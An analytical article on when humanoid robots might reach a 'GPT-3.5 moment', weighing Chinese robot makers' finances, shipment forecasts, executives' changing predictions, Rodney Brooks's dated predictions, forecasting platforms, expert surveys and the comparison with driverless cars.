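Investors have been much more enthusiastic than factory managers. Unitree raised $900 million in August 2026 at a $9 billion valuation, and was worth $66 billion after trading opened in Shanghai, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Large first-day rises aren't unusual in China, because regulators tend to keep offer prices low. Caixin reported that the shares opened about 15% lower the next day, after Wang Xingxing said robots weren't ready for large-scale factory work.

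The shares reached 1,100 yuan on the first day of trading, fell to 405 in mid-October and had recovered to 746 by 1 December. Robots' abilities can't have changed that much in 15 weeks, so the share price is a poor guide to when humanoid robots will reach a "GPT-3.5" moment. In late October the company was worth about 281 billion yuan, or roughly 120 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, so investors were paying almost entirely for future growth.

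Unitree's own results are good but less dramatic. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) highlights rises of 56% in revenue and 271% in net profit over the first nine months. Caixin focuses on the third quarter, when revenue rose 70% but total profit fell 28%. Both accounts show Unitree makes money, which is unusual for a young robotics company. But its growth has slowed considerably from the period between 2023 and 2025, when revenue more than tripled each year on average.

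AGIBOT is still private. In July it was planning a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, according to Zoe Chan's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* (2026). By October it was close to raising up to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan, somewhat above the July range. An investor said the new funding would delay the listing past 2026, because companies normally have to wait 120 days after such a round, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026).

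AGIBOT wants revenue of over 10 billion yuan in 2027. It had 1.05 billion in 2025 and almost 2 billion in the first half of 2026, so if the second half is similar, 2027 revenue would have to be about two and a half times that of 2026. Its total revenue in the first half came to about 200,000 yuan per humanoid shipped. At that rate, 10 billion yuan would mean shipping about 50,000 humanoids, roughly what Counterpoint expects the entire industry to ship in 2026. AGIBOT could reach the target with fewer if its data and rental businesses grow faster than its robot sales.

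AGIBOT's target is ambitious but compatible with other forecasts. In February, Counterpoint predicted that worldwide revenue from humanoids would reach $4.4 billion in 2027, almost nine times the 2025 figure. The target is about a third of that 2027 forecast, and AGIBOT already had more than a quarter of the market in 2025.

### Forecasts that were too low

Analysts have repeatedly had to raise their forecasts. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted 14,000 shipments in China. It later doubled that to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June. In April, the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese output to grow by up to 94%, according to I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 robots worldwide for all of 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and its 2026 count was already more than double that by the end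 of September.

| Forecaster | Market | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June | China | 50,000 | 446,000 |
| Counterpoint, August | World | Over 50,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global, August | World | About 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC, October | World | – | Over 750,000 |

In April, IDC predicted about 510,000 for 2030. Its forecast rose by almost half in six months, which shows how much these long-range forecasts depend on the latest sales. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to be worth $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030.

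These forecasts could all come true without robots reaching the GPT-3.5 milestone. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million shipments in 2030 but doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach the mass market within five years. Half a million robots working as guides, performers or single-task factory workers would make a large industry but wouldn't fulfill Yao's prediction. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and data collection over the next five years, but many of those jobs may also involve only a narrow range of tasks.

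### Early demand or too much capacity

In 2025, the Chinese government publicly warned of a bubble because companies were slow to find commercial uses for their robots. Chinese makers already had more than 330 models between them. By August 2026, 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

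Regulators then used informal guidance to slow stock market listings by humanoid robot makers. Sources told Reuters that regulators wanted to know whether revenue from state-backed projects reflected real demand. One source said listings were effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban. Leju, the fifth-largest maker in Counterpoint's first-half ranking, suspended its listing process on 30 September.

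Some companies are building capacity ahead of orders. The Shanghai startup Matrix Robotics had about 1,000 orders in June and had made only a few hundred robots, but said it could deliver 5,000 within the year. Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, expects makers that expanded before they had proven demand to face more pressure to merge from 2027. The analytics firm GGII expects at least 15% of Chinese makers to fail or find a buyer within three years.

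AGIBOT, at least, seems to be selling nearly all the humanoids it builds. Counterpoint's figures suggest the company shipped roughly 19,300 between the start of 2025 and September 2026, close to the 20,000 it says it had built by then. This is only a partial check, because analysts often rely on makers' own figures. It also doesn't show whether buyers are using the robots.

The strongest evidence of real demand is customers spending their own money and buying again. Theme parks expanding their robot fleets suggest such demand, as do sales abroad, which Chinese local governments don't pay for. But exports may get harder, because new US rules generally keep new foreign-made models of advanced robots off the US market, and China will require export licences for large legged robots from 29 December.

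Both readings are partly right. People want robots that entertain, teach and collect data, and this demand came sooner than analysts expected. But makers have also built factories for a much larger market, for robots that do ordinary work, and that market has barely begun. Rising shipments are therefore good evidence that companies can mass-produce humanoids, but weak evidence that robots are becoming more capable. Similarly, a fall in shipments wouldn't show that Yao was wrong about the technology.

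But a long funding shortage could delay Yao, because someone has to pay for the data. Embodied AI companies raised 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, down from a quarterly average of 46.8 billion in the first two, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). Large funding rounds have also become rarer. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026) found only two above 1 billion yuan between the start of October and mid-November, compared with 25 in the first half of the year.

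Investment fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Caixin. A year at October's pace would still bring in about 104 billion yuan, more than the 73.5 billion total that Global Times gives for embodied AI and robotics by the end of 2025. The two figures may cover different companies, but the industry still seems to have plenty of money for collecting data and training larger models.

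## Other forecasts and how they have held up

Most of the public forecasts Yao's competitors made in 2026 are for 2027 or 2028, before his three-to-five-year window opens, even though that window was supposed to cover the range of opinion in his industry. This makes Yao one of the more cautious Chinese robot makers.

### Six dates for a breakthrough

The earliest date comes from Gao Yang, Spirit AI's chief scientist, who expects a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, according to AsiaOne. GMT8 Press' *It will take another two years for humanoid robots' Chat GPT moment* (2026) reports that in March Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime co-founder and chair of ACE Robotics, put the "ChatGPT moment" two years away. In August his estimate was the end of 2027. Wang He, Galbot's founder and chief technology officer, expects the moment by the end of 2028, according to China Daily's July report. Wang Xingxing of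 Unitree said in October that it could come within a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

In the United States, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of five years in September 2025 for a harder goal, a robot that runs a household by itself. He was reluctant to name a year. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he first said "single-digit" years, and that even this assumed a bit of luck. Patel then narrowed the range step by step until Levine settled on five.

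| Speaker | Date of forecast | What robots will do | When | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang | September 2026 | Make a reasonable attempt at a spoken request | By mid-2027 | Co-founded Spirit AI |
| Wang Xiaogang | March and August 2026 | Have a "ChatGPT moment" (no success rate given) | March 2028, later the end of 2027 | Chairs ACE Robotics |
| Wang Xingxing | October 2026 | Complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | October 2027 to October 2028 | Heads Unitree |
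| Wang He | July 2026 | Succeed 70% to 80% of the time at tasks they never trained for | By the end of 2028 | Founded Galbot |
| Yao Maoqing | September 2026 | Succeed 80% to 90% of the time at common, everyday tasks | September 2029 to September 2031 | Senior executive at AGIBOT, heads Maniformer |
| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Run a household without help | About 2030 | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |

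### 80% of tasks and 80% success

Gao's event is the easiest in the table to achieve. Gao predicted only that a robot will carry out reasonable actions "to attempt the task", although the Reuters story on AsiaOne opens with the stronger claim that robots will complete most general-purpose tasks as soon as next year. GPT-6 Astra may already be close to what Gao described, since it completed 31% of RoboDojo's open-ended tasks in simulation. Gao could therefore be right about mid-2027 even if robots are still far from the GPT-3.5 milestone.

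Gao is more cautious about useful work. He expects factory applications over the next one to two years and simpler jobs in commercial services in about two years. He called homes "far harder than both" and gave no date for them. If household chores count as common, everyday tasks, Gao may not expect Yao's milestone any sooner than Yao does.

Wang Xingxing's 80% and Yao's 80% measure different things. Suppose a household has ten chores. One robot does eight of them perfectly and can't do the other two, so it can do 80% of the chores. A second robot attempts all ten and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If each chore comes up equally often, both robots have an overall success rate of 80%. But the first robot's owner soon learns which two chores to do by hand, while the second robot's owner has to check everything it does. If a robot must succeed 95% of the time before we say it can do a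 chore, the second robot can't do any of them.

Wang Xingxing's definition also allows for failure in a fifth of unfamiliar settings. Suppose a robot only just meets his standard, and let r be its success rate on the tasks it can do. If it fails at everything else, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 0.8 × r = 0.64r

At r = 90%, that comes to 58%, well below the 80% that Yao's milestone requires. The real figure should be higher, because a robot would probably have some success outside its best tasks and settings. Wang Xingxing's definition sounds stricter because it specifies unfamiliar places, but the event he describes could still come first.

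Wang He's definition is the closest to a test of breadth, because it covers only tasks the robot has not been specifically trained for. In RoboColosseum's open track, which had the same condition, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Reaching 70% on similar tasks by the end of 2028 would take more than a fivefold improvement in about two years. At a Shanghai conference in July, visitors moved the bread and the kettle while Galbot's G1 was making breakfast, and the robot adjusted each time. It was coping with interference in a job its makers had chosen, which is much easier than doing a job it has never practised.

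The forecast dates differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. Yao's own July date was for a looser milestone, the first clear signs of general abilities, and falls roughly two years before the start of his Macau window.

But the hardest event in the table doesn't have the latest date. Levine estimated that in about 2030 a robot will be able to take standing instructions, such as having dinner ready at six and doing the laundry on Saturdays, and follow them for six months or a year. Such a robot would almost certainly have passed Yao's milestone already, so Levine's estimate implies that the milestone will come near the start of Yao's window or before it.

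The forecasters also disagree about what robots lack. Wang Xiaogang tied his date to a target of 10 million hours of data by the end of 2027, a tenth of what Yao thinks robots need. Companies are collecting recordings so quickly that they could well meet that target, but that might still not be enough. Wang Xingxing expects the breakthrough to come mainly from general-purpose AI.

### Wang Xingxing's changing forecasts

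Wang Xingxing has the longest public record of the six, with three forecasts in 14 months:

| Date | Forecast | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to five years | August 2026 | August 2030 |
| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | August 2028 | August 2036 |
| October 2026 | A year or two | October 2027 | October 2028 |

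Liu and Qiao (2025) report the first forecast, by Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing, in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*. His test at the time was whether a robot could hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place. Another report from the same conference, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025), gives three to five years for the "ChatGPT moment" and one to three for robots that can do tasks in unfamiliar environments by themselves. The reports agree on the upper limit of five years but not on the lower one, possibly because Wang was answering different questions.

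By November 2025 he had replaced the bottle-of-water test with the 80% standard. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* quotes him as saying that anyone who reached it "next year or the year after" would lead the world. He didn't predict that anyone would reach it that soon.

In August 2026 he doubled his upper limit to ten years. He said his robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. He also said their movements could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Part of the change from 2025 may reflect a harder test, since the 2025 test, handing over a bottle, was a single task. News coverage emphasized different ends of his range. Fortune's headline described robots as years from the moment, while the summary of The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts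 AI breakthrough for humanoid robots* gives only "two to three years".

Less than eight weeks later, he cut the latest date by almost eight years. He kept the 80% standard, so a change of definition can't explain the earlier date. He credited GPT-6, which he said had greatly improved understanding across the industry. Unitree was trying it on all kinds of robots with "very good" results, and he thought GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might completely remove the remaining obstacles. He called "not believing in AI enough" his biggest mistake of the past decade or so.

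GPT-6 Astra's strength with unfamiliar instructions supports this explanation, but its trouble with precise movements doesn't. The new forecast also fits Wang Xingxing's argument in 2025 that the industry paid too much attention to data and not enough to model design. But he is now relying on another company's unreleased product. In the same speech he said that large-scale use would require robots to become more versatile and efficient, which he thought likely "in the next few years". So even if he is right about the moment, useful robots may take longer.

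None of the three forecasts has failed, because the first runs until 2030. But a range of one to five years is hard to get wrong. He also went from ten years to two in a single autumn, which suggests that his dates largely reflect the latest news and will probably change again after GPT-7.

### What forecasters have to gain

Everyone in the table has a commercial interest in robots. A near date can help a company raise money or recruit engineers. Spirit AI has raised more than $670 million since 2024 and needs investors to believe that its software will soon be valuable. Wang Xingxing gave his cautious forecast the day after Unitree's listing, when the company had already raised its money. He gave his optimistic one in mid-October, when its shares were close to their lowest point. The timing is a reason to be careful with both forecasts, but it doesn't show that he was trying to influence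 the price. GPT-6 also gave him a reason to reconsider.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which leaders of some humanoid makers tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who heads the American startup Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. He thought the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready. His remark is more credible because he could lose investors by making it.

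University posts don't guarantee independence either. Gao, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, and Levine, a professor at Berkeley, have both started companies, as people who know enough to make a good forecast often have.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because his company Robust AI sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories that might otherwise buy humanoids. But he has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018 and reviews them every year, which no robot maker in the table has done.

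In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks listed the predictions that were still open. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now thinks the last two dates may be too early, because he has seen no laboratory demonstration. He says the homes in makers' videos have wide, clear walkways and no people in them. RoboColosseum's tests in Malaysian homes support his view.

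Brooks says his predictions have held up well, and that overall he was slightly too optimistic. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 fails only if it happens sooner, and counts as correct even if it never happens. Brooks also grades his own predictions, and 18 months early he marked as correct two for 2028, one about robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help and one about robots that carry parcels from a van into a house. He is probably right about both, but we can't infer from them when such robots will arrive.

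Brooks's descriptions of current robots have held up less well. In January he wrote that humanoid makers' robots "have not demonstrated any practical work", but by then Figure's robots had finished months of work at BMW. He also wrote that humanoids couldn't get up after a fall, although Wang Xingxing had said two months earlier that Unitree's could. But Brooks also predicted in September 2025 that humanoids would get wheels and people would still call them humanoids. Most of the humanoids now working in Chinese factories have wheels.

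He most recently predicted that robots' usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that it may still improve a lot by then, so he and Yao could both be right.

### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites collect estimates from people, most of whom don't sell robots. As of October 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a median date of August 2032 for a "reliable and general household robot". The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. If the probability rises evenly between April 2029 and the median, that implies about a 30% chance of such a robot before 2030 and a 43% chance by the end of Yao's window.

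Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more optimistic. In December 2025, they gave a 49% chance that a robot able to do household chores very reliably would be developed before 2030 (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). A reliable household robot is a higher standard than Yao's 80% to 90% success, so both platforms' forecasts are compatible with his milestone arriving somewhat earlier.

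These numbers are about a year old, and at least one related forecast has since changed a lot. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* covers a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The probability rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Unitree's G1 already costs less than $20,000, and a cheap robot that learns from video could still fail at most of what it learns.

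### Surveys of experts

The most prominent recent survey estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation". The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Both dates assume that AI reaches this level this century. The question leaves out primarily physical occupations, so neither date is a forecast for humanoid robots.

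The same survey shows that experts can underestimate how fast AI will progress. In April and May, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a model reached 3.1 hours. Software is much easier to test and improve than a robot, but this is a reason not to assume that independent forecasters are right whenever they are more cautious than companies.

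In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees and others what would happen to the US economy if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The answers concern growth and employment under that assumption, and don't give a date for capable robots.

In an older survey, reported in The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023), AI experts estimated that robots could do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033. Estimates for washing dishes, cleaning, cooking and laundry were between 43% and 47%. The Star describes the figures for individual chores as the share of experts who expect a robot to do each one, but the 39% average as a share of chores, and these can't both be right. If the average is a share of chores, it is about half of Wang Xingxing's 80%, and for a date at least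 five years later than his. The experts answered before today's VLAs existed, so their estimates may be out of date.

Sceptics have also been wrong about investment. The State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would fall, but it rose. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* concludes that the forecast confused whether humanoids will work commercially with whether investors will keep funding the attempt.

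### The comparison with driverless cars

People who expect delays usually point to driverless cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, persuaded many people that such cars could be practical. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told a16z that Google started its project in 2009 with about a dozen people, many of them from the DARPA competitions. Brooks rode in one of Google's cars on a California highway in 2012.

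Waymo, which grew out of that project, operated in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Driverless cars made only 0.27% of US rideshare trips in late 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The median expert in the survey he describes expects 20% by the end of 2030, which would require the share to double about once a year. After decades of slow progress, adoption may now be speeding up.

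Self-driving cars took 13 years to go from Brooks's ride to service in five cities. If household robots took as long from April 2025, when Physical Intelligence introduced a model for homes outside its training data, they would reach a similar stage in about 2038. This estimate depends on the starting event, however, and counting from the 1987 talk makes the delay three times as long.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee draws a similar lesson from covering driverless cars and sidewalk robots, which he says "always take longer than you think they will." In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives a median of 50 years for AI that can sustain itself without people, while the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten. Such an AI would have to do far more physical work than Yao's milestone requires, but the gap between the two forecasts shows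 that even people who don't sell robots disagree widely.

Levine thinks robots will develop faster than self-driving cars, partly because computers were bad at interpreting what they saw in 2009 and are much better now. Language models can also supply some common sense, such as what a slippery-floor sign means. A robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it, for example by refolding a T-shirt, while a car may not get a second chance. Companies can start with one safe, narrow job and add others. These are good reasons to expect faster progress with laundry, but they apply less well to handling hot oil or helping an elderly person out of bed. Levine himself says that handling objects is in some ways a "much, much harder problem" than driving.

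Another weakness of the comparison is that driverless cars had to be more reliable. No city would accept a taxi that completed only nine journeys in ten, so developers spent years on rare and dangerous situations. A robot could fail 10% to 20% of the time and still meet the GPT-3.5 milestone, which also doesn't require a large fleet or a profitable service. Robots could therefore reach it long before they matched Waymo's position today. The history of driverless cars is better evidence about when robots will be common in homes than about whether Yao's date is right.

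Even Waymo's cars still need human help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at some junctions. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked streets. A household robot that succeeds 90% of the time might also need human help when it gets stuck. A million such robots, each doing ten chores a day, would produce a million failures a day for people to sort out.
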